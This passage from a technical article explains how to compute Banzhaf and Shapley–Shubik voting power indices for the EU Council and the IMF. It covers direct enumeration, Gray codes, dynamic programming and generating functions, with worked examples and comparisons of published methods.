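| The nine states from Belgium to Denmark | 1 | 2.62% to 1.70% | +0.017 | +19 |
| The eleven states from Finland to Malta | 0 | 1.64% to 0.83% | +0.030 | +21 |

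The rule has almost no effect on the Banzhaf index. Germany loses 17 of 67,108,864 possible swings, which changes its index by 0.00000025. The effect on the Shapley–Shubik index is larger. Germany's share falls from 17.87% to 17.66%, and Malta's rises from 0.83% to 0.86%, a relative increase of about 3.6%.

The two indices react so differently because only the Shapley–Shubik index weights swings by coalition size. In a body of 27, it gives a swing at a coalition of 24 about 32,000 times the weight of one at a coalition of 13. In Straffin's two models, one of the 21 coalitions forms about once in 6.4 million votes if each member flips a coin, but once in 3,900 if all members vote yes with the same randomly drawn probability.

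Dropping the rule affects only 21 coalitions but moves Germany's indices by 0.2 points. Rounding populations to units of 10,000 probably misjudges several thousand coalitions but moves the indices by only about 0.001 points. The usual justification for dropping the rule overlooks this because it relies on the number of coalitions. Petróczy and Csató argue that the rule affects only 21 of at least 67 million blocking coalitions. They quote Werner Kirsch, who calls its effect "negligible" and "of (almost) no consequence for the power indices", and cite work by Petróczy and others that attributes the effect on the Shapley–Shubik index to "rounding errors". *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) leaves the rule out for simplicity and reports both indices.

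Kurz and Napel tested the claim for the 28 members of 2014, when the rule added ten winning coalitions. The absolute changes in all members' indices added up to 0.0000009 for the normalised Banzhaf index and 0.00537 for the Shapley–Shubik index. The hand method above, with ten trios and 28 members, gives 1,320/245,700, which is also 0.00537. For the 27 members with the 2022 figures, it gives 0.0098, nearly twice as much.

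Petróczy and Csató also leave the rule out because they mainly compare possible rules with the present one. The resulting error only partly cancels in such a comparison, because the number of trios depends on the population quota. If the quota were 61%, a trio would need more than 39% of the population to block a proposal, and only six trios have that. Malta's index would then be too low by 6/70,200 instead of 21/70,200. The difference is about 2.5% of Malta's index, which is more than the largest loss that Petróczy and Csató report for any state under a rule of 61% and 14 states (1.98%).

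So a Shapley–Shubik calculation for the Council should include the rule. This takes one extra comparison in a program that visits every coalition, and the formula above corrects results already computed without the rule.

### Why one set of weights is not enough

No single list of weights with one quota can replace the three conditions. The proof uses a trade, the game theory term for an exchange of members between coalitions.

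Two losing coalitions can both become winning ones by trading members. The first coalition is the 14 largest states, which have 90% of the population but are one state short. The second is every state except Germany, France, Finland and Slovakia. It has 23 members but only 63.8% of the population. If Germany moves to the second coalition and Cyprus and Malta move to the first, both win, because the first then has 15 states with 72% of the population and the second has 22 states with 82%.

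This could not happen with a single list of weights. The exchange leaves the two coalitions' combined weight unchanged, but that weight would have to be less than twice the quota before the exchange and at least twice the quota after it.

If a single weighted game can't represent a voting rule, the next best thing is a list of weighted games, all of which a coalition must win. The smallest number of games needed is called the rule's dimension. A rule with two independent requirements typically has dimension 2, as the procedure for amending Canada's constitution does. The Nice rule has dimension 3. In 1995 the mathematician Alan Taylor still did not know of any real voting system with a dimension above 2.

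Without the blocking-minority rule, the present rule would have dimension 2, with one game for the states and one for the population. The blocking-minority rule is an "or", which is very awkward to express as a list of games joined only by "and". Every losing coalition must fail at least one game on the list, and every winning coalition must pass them all, including those that win only because they have 24 members.

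One losing coalition lacks Germany, France, Finland and Slovakia, and another lacks Italy, Spain, Poland and Romania. Each has 23 members but too little population to win. They share nineteen states. Adding Spain, Poland, Romania, Finland and Slovakia to those nineteen gives a coalition of 24, which wins despite lacking Germany, France and Italy. Adding Germany, France and Italy instead gives 22 states with 74% of the population, which also wins. By the same argument as before, no single weighted game can reject both of the original coalitions and accept both of the new ones, so the list needs a separate game for each losing coalition.

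Kurz and Napel found seven losing coalitions in the Council of 28, every two of which conflict in this way, so the dimension is at least 7. That was a record for a real institution, and they noted that the United Kingdom's departure would not undo it.

The dimension can be no larger than the number of losing coalitions that would win if any other state joined, which was 7,179,233. For each one, giving weight 1 to every state outside it and setting the quota at 1 produces a game that rejects only that coalition and the smaller ones inside it. Kurz and Napel lowered the limit to 13,368 by finding games that each reject many of these coalitions at once. They left the exact dimension as an open challenge in 2015.

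The high dimension is no obstacle to computing power indices, because a program can combine weighted games with "or" as easily as with "and". Kurz and Napel proved that when both are allowed, three weighted games are the minimum needed. A program that visits every coalition therefore makes at most three comparisons for each. A program that counts coalitions by total weight must track both the number of states and the population, since neither total alone determines whether a coalition wins.

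## Visiting every coalition once

Direct enumeration applies the definitions literally. A program goes through all the coalitions, tests each one against the voting rule and counts the swings. For the Council of 27, the program needs only the populations and the test from the previous section.

### Numbers as membership lists

In a body of 27 members, a coalition can be written as a 27-digit binary number, with each digit 1 if the corresponding member is in the coalition and 0 if not. Each whole number from 0 to 2²⁷ − 1 (134,217,727) then represents exactly one coalition, so counting through this range visits every coalition once.

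For each number, the program reads the digits, counts the coalition's members, adds up their weights and applies the rule. If the coalition wins, the program checks whether it would still win without each member in turn. If it would not, that member is critical and has a swing, which the program records under the number of other members in the coalition.

```
set swings[i][s] = 0 for every member i and size s
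for c = 0 to 2^n - 1
    k = 0,  P = 0
    for each member i whose digit in c is 1
        k = k + 1,  P = P + weight[i]
    if wins(k, P)
        for each member i whose digit in c is 1
            if not wins(k - 1, P - weight[i])
                add 1 to swings[i][k - 1]
```

Here `wins` is the voting rule as a function of the number of members and their total weight. In the body of five from the first section, with weights 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, it is just "P is at least 6". If A has the last binary digit, B the one before it, and so on, the numbers 12 to 16 give these results:

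| Number | Digits (E D C B A) | Coalition | Total | Result | Swings recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 1 1 0 0 | C D | 2 | loses | none |
| 13 | 0 1 1 0 1 | A C D | 6 | wins | A, C and D at size 2 |
| 14 | 0 1 1 1 0 | B C D | 5 | loses | none |
| 15 | 0 1 1 1 1 | A B C D | 9 | wins | A at size 3 |
| 16 | 1 0 0 0 0 | E | 1 | loses | none |

After visiting all 32 numbers, the program has counted 1, 6 and 4 swings for A at sizes 1, 2 and 3, the same as in the hand count. The formulas from the first section turn these tallies into both indices. For the Council, the tallies fill a table of 27 members by 27 sizes. Under the present rule, only sizes 14 to 23 can have swings, because 13 states plus one more are too few to win, and 24 states already win without another.

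Leech describes a loop that adds the Shapley–Shubik factor to a running total at every swing. Tallying swings by coalition size is safer because the tallies are whole numbers, so rounding can enter only in the last few multiplications.

Some programs count swings for the Banzhaf index but do not use them to compute the Shapley–Shubik index. Heller (2026), in *Voting power indices*, a tutorial in the statistical language R, counts Banzhaf swings as above for the ten largest states of the Nice period, with a quota of 160 out of 221 votes, but estimates the Shapley–Shubik index from 100,000 random orderings. The Banzhaf count shows that the six largest states have equal power. Their Shapley–Shubik estimates run from 12.29% for Poland to 12.60% for Italy, although the exact value for each is 157/1,260, or 12.46%. The program had already visited all 1,024 coalitions, so recording the swings by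 coalition size would have given the exact values.

### Finding the critical members

Applying the whole rule again for each member is unnecessary. In a weighted voting game, a member is critical if its weight is larger than the coalition's surplus over the quota. The Council's rule reduces to nearly the same comparison:

- In a winning coalition of exactly 15 states, all 15 are critical.
- In one of 16 to 24 states, a state is critical if its population exceeds the coalition's surplus over the 65% threshold. (If 24 states win despite having too little population, the surplus is negative and all 24 are critical.)
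- In one of 25 or more, nobody is critical.

About 17.7 million coalitions, or 13.2% of the total, win under the present rule, and they have about 17 members on average. Finding the critical members therefore takes about 300 million comparisons. Leech instead checks, for each losing coalition, which outsiders would make it win. This gives the same tallies, but most coalitions lose, so the Council calculation would take about 1.6 billion comparisons unless the program skipped coalitions too small for any single outsider to make them win.

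A program can also compute voting power without searching for critical members. *Voting in the European Union*, a 2004 paper on the Council's voting weights, derives a country's power from the number of winning coalitions that include it minus the number that do not. This difference equals the country's swings, because any coalition that wins without a member also wins with it. In the body of five, A belongs to 12 of the 13 winning coalitions, so it has 12 − 1 = 11 swings. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the program counts the winning coalitions separately for each size. A member's swings at size s are the winning coalitions of s + 1 members that include it, minus the winning coalitions of s members that do not.

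### One addition instead of 27

Adding up each coalition's population from scratch takes up to 27 additions. Most of that work repeats additions made for the previous coalition. For example, coalitions 12 and 13 in the table differ only in A. In plain counting order, each step changes only about two digits on average, though some change more, such as the step from 15 to 16, which changes all five.

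A Gray code removes the awkward steps. Mütze (2022), in *Combinatorial Gray codes*, defines one as a listing that contains each object exactly once and in which neighbours differ only by a small change. For coalitions, the small change is one member joining or leaving. The usual order for the body of five begins like this:

| Step | Change | Coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | nobody | 0 |
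| 1 | A joins | A | 4 |
| 2 | B joins | A B | 7 |
| 3 | A leaves | B | 3 |
| 4 | C joins | B C | 4 |
| 5 | A joins | A B C | 8 |
| 6 | B leaves | A C | 5 |
| 7 | A leaves | C | 1 |
| 8 | D joins | C D | 2 |
| 9 | A joins | A C D | 6 |

The program decides which member to change by counting how many times 2 divides the step number. If the step number is odd, A changes. If 2 divides it once, as with 2, 6 and 10, B changes, and if 2 divides it twice, as with 4 and 12, C changes. Each step takes one addition or subtraction to update the population total and another to update the number of members. The last coalition in this order contains only the last member, so if the final total differs from that member's population, there is a mistake.

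Populations should stay whole numbers here. Shares such as 18.59% have no exact binary form, and the rounding errors can build up over 134 million additions and subtractions.

Leech also visits the coalitions in an order that changes one member at a time. He calls this a "Hamilton walk", a route that visits each corner of a 27-dimensional cube once. He counts n operations for each total, although one is enough when only one member changes.

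The next table compares the work of adding up populations for 27 members.

| Design | Additions |
|---|---|
| A separate pass for each member, with every total added afresh | up to 49 billion |
| One pass, with every total added afresh | up to 3.6 billion |
| One pass in counting order, updating the digits that change | 268 million |
| One pass with a Gray code | 134 million |

The first design follows the definitions, which describe one member's swings at a time, so it tests each coalition again for every member. The Gray code saves less than it appears to in the table, because all three one-pass designs also need the 300 million comparisons to find critical members. Additions and comparisons together fall from 3.9 billion to about 430 million, a ninefold saving, most of which is already achieved by updating in ordinary counting order.

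A separate pass for each member makes more sense if the program can skip most of the coalitions, as in an enumeration method by Matsui and Matsui. This method fixes the members' votes one by one, from the heaviest member down, and stops as soon as the outcome is certain. In the body of five, A and B together have 7 votes, so all eight coalitions that contain both of them win. One of these has two members, three have three, three have four and one has five. If A and B both vote no, the others have at most 3 votes and all eight coalitions lose. These two cases settle half of the 32 coalitions. To find a member's swings, the program runs this count twice on the other members, once with the full quota and once with the quota reduced by that member's weight, and subtracts the first result from the second.

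### Memory and processors

Every one-pass design can discard each coalition after processing it, so the program only needs to store the current total, the populations and the tallies, which fit in a few kilobytes.

Other programs first store data for every coalition. The Python code in the blog post *Voting power (2)* builds a list of all coalitions before testing any of them, then adds up a winning coalition's votes again for each member it checks. This works for a handful of voters, but for 27 the list alone would take more than 20 gigabytes. The *Compute Banzhaf value* function in the R package CoopGame requires a list of the values of all non-empty coalitions, which takes about 1.1 gigabytes for 27 members at R's usual eight bytes per number. The exact calculator in the Python library shapiq uses a table with one row per coalition and one column per member, which would take 3.6 gigabytes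 even at one byte per entry.

These packages also handle cooperative games in which a coalition's value can be any number, and storing the values avoids recalculating them. Voting needs much less space because each result, win or lose, takes one bit, so the results for all coalitions in a 27-member body fit into 17 megabytes. Checking a swing then means looking up two results, with and without the member. Storing the results is worthwhile if the voting rule is slow to evaluate, but the Council's rule is not.

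The work also divides easily among processors, because no coalition's result depends on another's. Fixing the votes of three members gives eight blocks of 16,777,216 coalitions each. With a Gray code, each processor adds up the total for its first coalition and then updates that total for each later one. Each processor should keep its own tallies until the end, because two processors adding to the same tally at once can leave a swing uncounted. Eight processors then finish in little more than an eighth of the time.

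### Members with equal votes

If two members have the same weight, swapping one for the other doesn't change a coalition's total weight, so a program can treat all coalitions that differ only by such swaps as one case. In the simplest version, all n members have equal weight and m of them are needed to win. Each member then has a swing whenever exactly m − 1 of the others vote yes. This happens in C(n − 1, m − 1) cases, the binomial coefficient that counts the ways to choose m − 1 members out of n − 1.

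Aziz and Paterson extend this to bodies where all weights but one are equal. Their formulas quickly solve the earlier example of 26 members with 10 votes, one with 1 vote and a quota of 131. The small member has a swing exactly when 13 of the others vote yes, which happens in C(26, 13) = 10,400,600 coalitions. A large member has C(25, 13) = 5,200,300 swings with the small member's support and the same number without it, so its total equals the small member's.

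With several different weights, a kind of coalition is a list of how many members it has from each class of equal members. A class of five can contribute 0 to 5 members, which is six possibilities, and the number of kinds is the product of these possibilities over all classes. Under the Nice votes, the 27 states fall into nine classes:

| Votes | 29 | 27 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
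| States | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Possibilities | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The product is 103,680 kinds of coalition, about 1/1,300 of the number of coalitions. Among the 25 states, no member had 14 votes and only two had 10, so there were 38,880 kinds.

One kind of coalition consists of all six states with 29 or 27 votes, Romania, the Netherlands, three of the 12-vote states, two of the 10-vote states and one of the 7-vote states. It has 14 members and 260 votes, so it wins with 5 votes to spare, and every member is critical. There are C(5, 3) × C(3, 2) × C(5, 1) = 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 coalitions of this kind. Germany is in all of them and gets 150 swings from this one test. Each 12-vote state is in three-fifths of them and gets 90, each 10-vote state gets 100 and each 7-vote state gets 30.

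Besides the limit of nᵏ for k different weights, Aziz and Paterson give a sharper estimate of the running time, k(n/k)ᵏ. It holds only if k is small compared with n, because it leaves out coalitions with no member from some class. For 27 members with 27 different weights, it gives 27 steps, although there are 2²⁷ kinds of coalition.

Grouping also works for the majority-of-states test, since all coalitions of one kind have the same number of members, but it fails for the population test. For example, in the Council of 27, four coalitions contain every state except three of the four 29-vote states. They are all of one kind, with 24 states and 258 votes each. If the three states left out are France, Italy and the United Kingdom, they have about 37% of the population and the coalition can pass a proposal. In the other three cases Germany is among the states left out, which together have more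 than 40%, so the coalition falls short of the required 62%.

Aziz and Paterson note that their algorithms do not extend naturally to several weighted games at once. When the voting rule includes populations, members belong to the same class only if they have equal votes and equal populations. In the 2022 figures all 27 populations differ, even when rounded to units of 10,000, so under the present rule each state forms its own class.

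Coarse rounding makes some members equal again, but not many. Plechanovová (2003), in *The Treaty of Nice and the Distribution of Votes in the Council*, measured population in tenths of a percent, the unit in a proposal from the treaty negotiations. Among her 25 states, Belgium, Czechia and Greece then have the same votes and population, as do the two states in each of three pairs. That leaves about 7.1 million kinds of coalition, a little over a fifth of the 33.6 million coalitions. The rounding also introduces errors, since her weights add up to 998 instead of 1,000 while the threshold remains 620. She accepted that the results might be slightly flawed.

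For the Nice rule, it is better to count by kinds and then correct for the few coalitions that the population test rejects. Baldwin and Widgren (2003), in *Decision-making and the Constitutional Treaty*, found that about 2.7 million coalitions of the 27 states have enough votes and that only 23 of these fail either of the other two tests. Sixteen of the 23 are the 13-state coalitions described in the last section, so the population test accounts for the other seven. Six of those seven are the three coalitions just mentioned, each counted with Malta (258 votes) and without it (exactly 255).

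### How published studies counted

Baldwin and Widgren used a computer to go through every combination of yes and no votes, over 134 million for the 27 states. Leech reports that direct enumeration is practical for the Council with up to 27 members, and puts the method's limit at about 30. Leech also reports that Felsenthal and Machover (2001) used it in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, which compared two possible rules for the Council of 27. Heller's comment in the R code gives a lower limit, "feasible for n <= 25 or so", which fits a slow loop in R.

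Plechanovová counted swings with a program called Nexus VP, but her paper does not describe its algorithm, so readers can check her results only by recalculating them.

More recent studies use ready-made packages. Petróczy and Csató used the Python package *powerindices* to calculate exact Shapley–Shubik indices for population thresholds from 51% to 80% and state thresholds from 11 to 20. A separate pass for each of these 300 rules would take 40 billion coalition visits. Direct enumeration could test each coalition against all 300 rules in a single pass, because a coalition's population and number of states don't depend on the thresholds.

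Kovács and colleagues used *power-bdd*, another Python package, to study EU enlargement. It represents the voting rule as a binary decision diagram, a network that branches on one member's vote at a time and merges branches when the remaining votes would have the same effect on both. The program can then count paths through the network without visiting each coalition. This matters more for their largest case, a Union of 36, where a full count with 36 steps per coalition would take about 40 minutes at a billion steps a second.

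## Counting coalitions by total weight

In a weighted voting game, whether a coalition wins depends only on its total weight, so a program needs to know how many coalitions have each total, but not which members are in them. The US Electoral College has 51 members and about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ coalitions, but its 538 votes allow only 539 different totals. On average, more than four trillion coalitions share each total.

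If the quota is q, a member with weight w has a swing for every coalition of the others whose total weight is from q − w to q − 1. Given a table of how many coalitions of the others have each total, the program only has to add up w neighbouring entries to count the member's swings.

### Filling in the table

The program builds the table one member at a time. Before anyone joins, there is one coalition, the empty one, with a total of 0. Each new member can stay out of an existing coalition, which leaves its total unchanged, or join it, which raises the total by w. So for every total x,

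new count at x = old count at x + old count at x − w

Computer scientists call this dynamic programming, which means solving a problem in stages and storing the result of each stage for the next. For the body of five from the first section, with weights 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the table looks like this:

| Total weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
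| Nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A added (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B added (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C added (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D added (1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| E added (1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, six coalitions have a total of 5. Three of them don't include E, and the other three had a total of 4 before E joined. The entries in the row add up to 32, the number of coalitions, and the entries for totals of 6 or more add up to 13, the number of winning coalitions.

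The program needs to store only one row, which it overwrites for each new member. It has to work down from the highest total. If it worked upwards while adding A, it would carry the empty coalition from 0 to 4 and then carry that new entry from 4 to 8, counting A twice.

The table saves nothing in a body this small, because its five stages have 55 entries and there are only 32 coalitions. With two more members of weight 1, there would be 91 entries and 128 coalitions, and the gap widens quickly as more members are added.

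### Taking a member out again

The last row counts coalitions of all five members, but A's swings depend on coalitions of the other four. The program could build a new table without A, and then another without B, and so on. It is much cheaper to undo the step that added the member. Every coalition that includes A is a coalition without A plus 4 votes, so

count without A at x = count at x − count without A at x − 4

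This time the program starts at the lowest total and works up, because each result depends on the result for a lower total. Coalitions with totals below 4 cannot include A, so their counts stay the same. The order in which the program added members to the table doesn't affect the counts, so it can remove any of them.

| Total weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Totals with a swing | Swings |
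|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | | |
| Without A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 to 5 | 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 11 |
| Without B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 to 5 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |
| Without C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The swings are the same as in the hand count. A body of 27 needs 27 additions of a member and 27 removals, and a removal takes as many steps as an addition. Building a separate table for each member would instead take 27 × 26 = 702 additions. Members with equal weights have equal swings, so one removal is enough for each different weight.

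### The same table as a polynomial

The first published version of this method used algebra instead of a table. Mann and Shapley's *Values of Large Games, VI* (RAND Corporation, 1962) calculated the exact Shapley–Shubik indices of the Electoral College, which they had only estimated from random orderings two years earlier. The exact results confirmed a systematic bias in favour of the larger states. Kakimura and Terai trace the algebra to a suggestion by David Cantor.

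Give each member a factor 1 + xʷ, where w is its weight, and multiply the factors. For the body of five this gives

(1 + x⁴)(1 + x³)(1 + x)³ = 1 + 3x + 3x² + 2x³ + 4x⁴ + 6x⁵ + 4x⁶ + 2x⁷ + 3x⁸ + 3x⁹ + x¹⁰

The product's coefficients are the last row of the table. Each term in the expansion takes either 1 or xʷ from every factor, leaving that member out or putting it in, and the exponents add up to the coalition's total weight. A polynomial whose coefficients count something in this way is called a generating function. Multiplying by another factor adds a member to the table, and dividing by 1 + x⁴ removes A.

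Steven Brams and Paul Affuso applied the idea to the Banzhaf index in 1976. The blog post *Voting power (2)* uses their formula on Luxembourg's position in 1958. The other five states have the polynomial

(1 + x⁴)³(1 + x²)² = 1 + 2x² + 4x⁴ + 6x⁶ + 6x⁸ + 6x¹⁰ + 4x¹² + 2x¹⁴ + x¹⁶

Luxembourg's swings are the coefficient of x¹¹, and there is no such term.

Mario Bilbao and three co-authors worked out the method's running time in *Generating functions for computing power indices efficiently* (2000) and also treated bodies in which a coalition must win two weighted games at once.

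The polynomial and the table involve the same arithmetic, except that computer algebra programs usually store only the nonzero terms, which saves work when few different totals occur. Kurz sees no benefit in polynomials for realistic bodies unless they are tiny, because nearly every total occurs in larger ones.

The saving disappears if the polynomial keeps track of individual members. A review in Spanish, Alonso Meijide and Casas Méndez's *Generating functions* (2009), proposes a single polynomial that gives all members' Banzhaf indices, with a separate variable for each member. In its example, [30; 28, 16, 5, 4, 3, 3], the first member has 30 swings and the others have two each. Because of the separate variables, no two coalitions share a term, so the polynomial has as many terms as direct enumeration has coalitions, 64 for six members and 134,217,728 for 27.

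### Adding coalition size

The Shapley–Shubik index requires swings sorted by the size of the coalition, so the table needs a second dimension. Each entry now counts the coalitions with a particular total and a particular number of members. When a member joins, the total rises by w and the size by 1. In the polynomial, each factor becomes 1 + yxʷ, and the exponent of y counts the members. For the body of five:

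| Size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | | | | | | | | | |
| 1 | | 3 | | 1 | 1 | | | | | | |
| 2 | | | 3 | | 3 | 3 | | 1 | | | |
| 3 | | | | 1 | | 3 | 3 | | 3 | | |
| 4 | | | | | | | 1 | 1 | | 3 | |
| 5 | | | | | | | | | | | 1 |

The program removes A as before, except that it subtracts the entry for 4 fewer votes and one fewer member. Of the coalitions without A that total 2 to 5 votes, one has a single member, six have two and four have three. These are the swings for A found in the first section.

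The whole calculation for a weighted voting game with total weight C fits in a few lines:

```
c[0][0] = 1, all other c[x][s] = 0
for each member i
    for x = C down to w[i]
        for s = 1 to n
            c[x][s] = c[x][s] + c[x - w[i]][s - 1]

for each member i
    d = copy of c
    for x = w[i] to C
        for s = 1 to n
            d[x][s] = d[x][s] - d[x - w[i]][s - 1]
    for s = 0 to n - 1
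        swings[i][s] = sum of d[x][s] for x from q - w[i] to q - 1
```

The Council's double majority seems to need a third dimension, since a coalition must have enough states as well as enough population. But the number of states is the coalition's size, which the table already records. Only the last line of the program changes. If q is the population threshold and a state has population w, its swings are these coalitions of the other 26 states:

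| States already in favour | Coalitions at which the state has a swing |
|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | none |
| 14 | those with a population of at least q − w |
| 15 to 22 | those with a population from q − w to q − 1 |
| 23 | those with a population below q |
| 24 or more | none |

If 14 states are in favour, the proposal fails whatever their population, so the new state has a swing whenever the enlarged coalition has enough population. If 23 are in favour, adding the new state makes 24, which is enough under the blocking-minority rule whatever their population. Including that rule, which most studies of the Council drop, therefore takes no extra computation here either.

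Rules with several weighted requirements need more dimensions. *Voting power in the European Union enlargement* (2002) and *Computing power indices in weighted multiple majority games* (Algaba, Bilbao and colleagues, 2003) extend the polynomials to double and triple majorities by giving each requirement its own variable. *Weighted multiple majority games with unions* (Alonso-Meijide, Bilbao and colleagues, 2009) adds blocs of members that agree to act together, and compares the Nice rule with the rule then about to replace it.

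The table's size is the product of the ranges of all the requirements, so it grows quickly as requirements are added. Under the Nice rule, the 27 states had 345 votes and about 490 million inhabitants. A table of votes, number of states and population in units of 10,000 would have 346 × 28 × 49,000 entries, about 475 million, which is more than three times the number of coalitions.

Leaving out the population test shrinks the table to 346 × 28 = 9,688 entries, which the program can build and use in about half a million steps. As the last section showed, the population test rejects only seven coalitions that pass the other tests, and the counts can be corrected for these by hand.

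### Counting the members who stay out

If the quota q is high, it is quicker to count downward from the full membership. A coalition wins if the members outside it have at most C − q votes, where C is the total of all weights. So the program can build a table of the votes held by members outside the coalition and stop at C − q.

In the body of five, C − q is 4, so a coalition wins if the absent members have at most 4 votes. The first five entries of the last row, 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 4, add up to 13, the number of winning coalitions. A is critical if the members absent from the coalition have between 1 and 4 votes, because losing A's 4 votes as well would raise the absent total above 4. The entries for those totals in the row without A are 3, 3, 2 and 3, so A again has 11 swings.

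Kurz introduced this improvement in his study of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose most important decisions need 85% of the votes. Counting the absent 15% instead of the 85% in favour makes the table 5.67 times smaller. With a 65% quota, such as the Council's population threshold, the table is 1.86 times smaller.

### From one member to all members

The dynamic programming in Matsui and Matsui's survey computes each member's indices separately, from a table of all the others. A first pass through the members, from heaviest to lightest, finds the null players, which can be left out without changing anyone else's index. A member is a null player if the largest losing total that the heavier members can form, plus the weights of this member and all lighter ones, is still below the quota. Luxembourg was a null player in the Council of 1958 because the largest losing total without it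 was 10, and its one vote raised that only to 11, below the 12 required.

Repeating the main count for each member multiplies the work by n. Takeaki Uno removed this repetition in *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games* (Uno, 2003; conference version 2012). His program builds one series of tables from the first member forwards and another from the last member backwards. For each member, it then combines the table for all earlier members with the table for all later members.

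In the body of five, A and B come before C and can form the totals 0, 3, 4 and 7 in one way each. D and E come after C and can form 0 in one way, 1 in two ways and 2 in one way. C has a swing when the others have exactly 5 votes. They can reach 5 as 4 + 1 in two ways or as 3 + 2 in one way, so C has three swings.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, combining two tables sorted by size would require matching every size in one with every size in the other. Uno avoids this by storing sums of the factorial terms s!(n − s − 1)! in the backward tables instead of coalition counts. He estimated that his method would be about 16 times faster than repeated counting for 50 members.

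Uno had already used the removal step to save memory, by recovering earlier forward tables instead of storing them. Kurz's method uses no backward tables and instead removes each member from the complete table. The next table compares the running times for computing the indices of all members. O(nq) means that the time grows at most in proportion to n times q, and Δ is the smaller of q and C − q + 1. The numbers in brackets are the values of these expressions for the Council, with populations in units of 10,000 (n = 27, q = 29,089, Δ = 15,663).

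| Method | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|
| A new table for each member | O(n²q) (21 million) | O(n³q) (573 million) |
| Uno | O(nq) (785,000) | O(n²q) (21 million) |
| Kurz | O(nΔ) (423,000) | O(n²Δ) (11 million) |
| Kakimura and Terai | O(n + q log q) (431,000) | O(nq log q) (12 million) |

These expressions leave out constant factors, so they cannot predict running times in seconds. They also apply only to a single weighted game. The Council's rule also tests the number of states, so even the Banzhaf index needs the table with sizes.

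The method of Kakimura and Terai no longer adds members one at a time. It relies on the fast Fourier transform, a procedure that multiplies two polynomials of length q in about q log q steps instead of q². Multiplying the members' factors one after another would not use this well, so the method takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of a single factor is

log(1 + xʷ) = xʷ − x²ʷ/2 + x³ʷ/3 − …

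Only the terms below the quota matter, and a heavy member has few of them. Germany, with a weight of 8,320, has three, while Malta, with 52, has 559. Members with equal weights have equal logarithms, so the program calculates each distinct logarithm only once. It adds up the logarithms and converts the sum back into the table with a series of fast multiplications.

The removal step also becomes shorter and needs no Fourier transform. The program first turns the table into running totals, which show how many coalitions have at most a given weight. In the body of five, the running totals for weights 0 to 5 are 1, 4, 7, 9, 13 and 19.

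Of the 19 losing coalitions, four include A, because A can be in a losing coalition only if its other members have at most 1 vote in total. Of the other 15, four would still lose if A joined, so A has 11 swings. The same argument takes more steps for a member with a smaller weight. There are 19 − 13 + 9 − 7 + 4 − 1 = 11 losing coalitions without C, and 13 − 9 + 7 − 4 + 1 = 8 of them would still lose if C joined, so C has three swings.

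Each of these alternating sums has about q/w terms. Computing them for all 27 Council states takes about 5,000 steps per coalition size, compared with up to 785,000 for a full removal.

One of the article's formulas for the Shapley–Shubik index starts the sum at q − w − 1 instead of q − w, which would give A 14 swings in the body of five. The formula that the algorithm uses is correct. Uno divides the number of swings by 2ⁿ, as do Kakimura and Terai, so their Banzhaf indices are half those defined in the first section.

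The new method is a theoretical advance, and the article gives no timings. For the Council, the table suggests no gain over Kurz's method, since log₂ q is about 15 and there are only 27 members. The new method would help most in bodies with hundreds of members. Kakimura and Terai's bounds use q but could use Δ, because a program can apply their polynomials to the absent members instead.

### The 188 members of the IMF

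The IMF's Board of Governors has one governor for each member country, and their votes depend mostly on each country's financial contribution. In Kurz's data for February 2016, 188 members had 3,572,928 votes, so an 85% majority could be reached with at most 535,939 votes absent. Building the table of absent votes takes about 100 million additions.

On a laptop processor, counting upward from zero took 4.73 seconds and counting downward took 0.67 seconds. With the removals, the Banzhaf calculation still took under 3 seconds. The Shapley–Shubik indices took minutes because their table also records coalition size.

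The number of coalitions has 57 digits, but a standard 64-bit integer holds only about 19. Software for very long numbers is slow, so Kurz stored the remainders of the counts after division by each of three primes just below 2⁶³, and did all the additions and subtractions on those remainders.

Three remainders are enough to recover the full number at the end, using the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 23 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. Working with remainders made the program more than six times faster. Staudacher and colleagues adopted the technique but found it faster than a general library for long numbers only when it used four primes or fewer. Bodies of up to 63 members don't need the technique, because all their counts fit into a 64-bit integer.

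The results show how much the choice of index matters when the quota is high. These are Kurz's figures for the votes of 2015, with the normalised Banzhaf index:

| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf, 85% quota | Shapley–Shubik, 85% quota | Banzhaf, 50% quota | Shapley–Shubik, 50% quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.81% | 2.85% | 6.02% | 5.17% | 5.80% |
| France | 4.29% | 2.84% | 4.31% | 3.89% | 4.22% |
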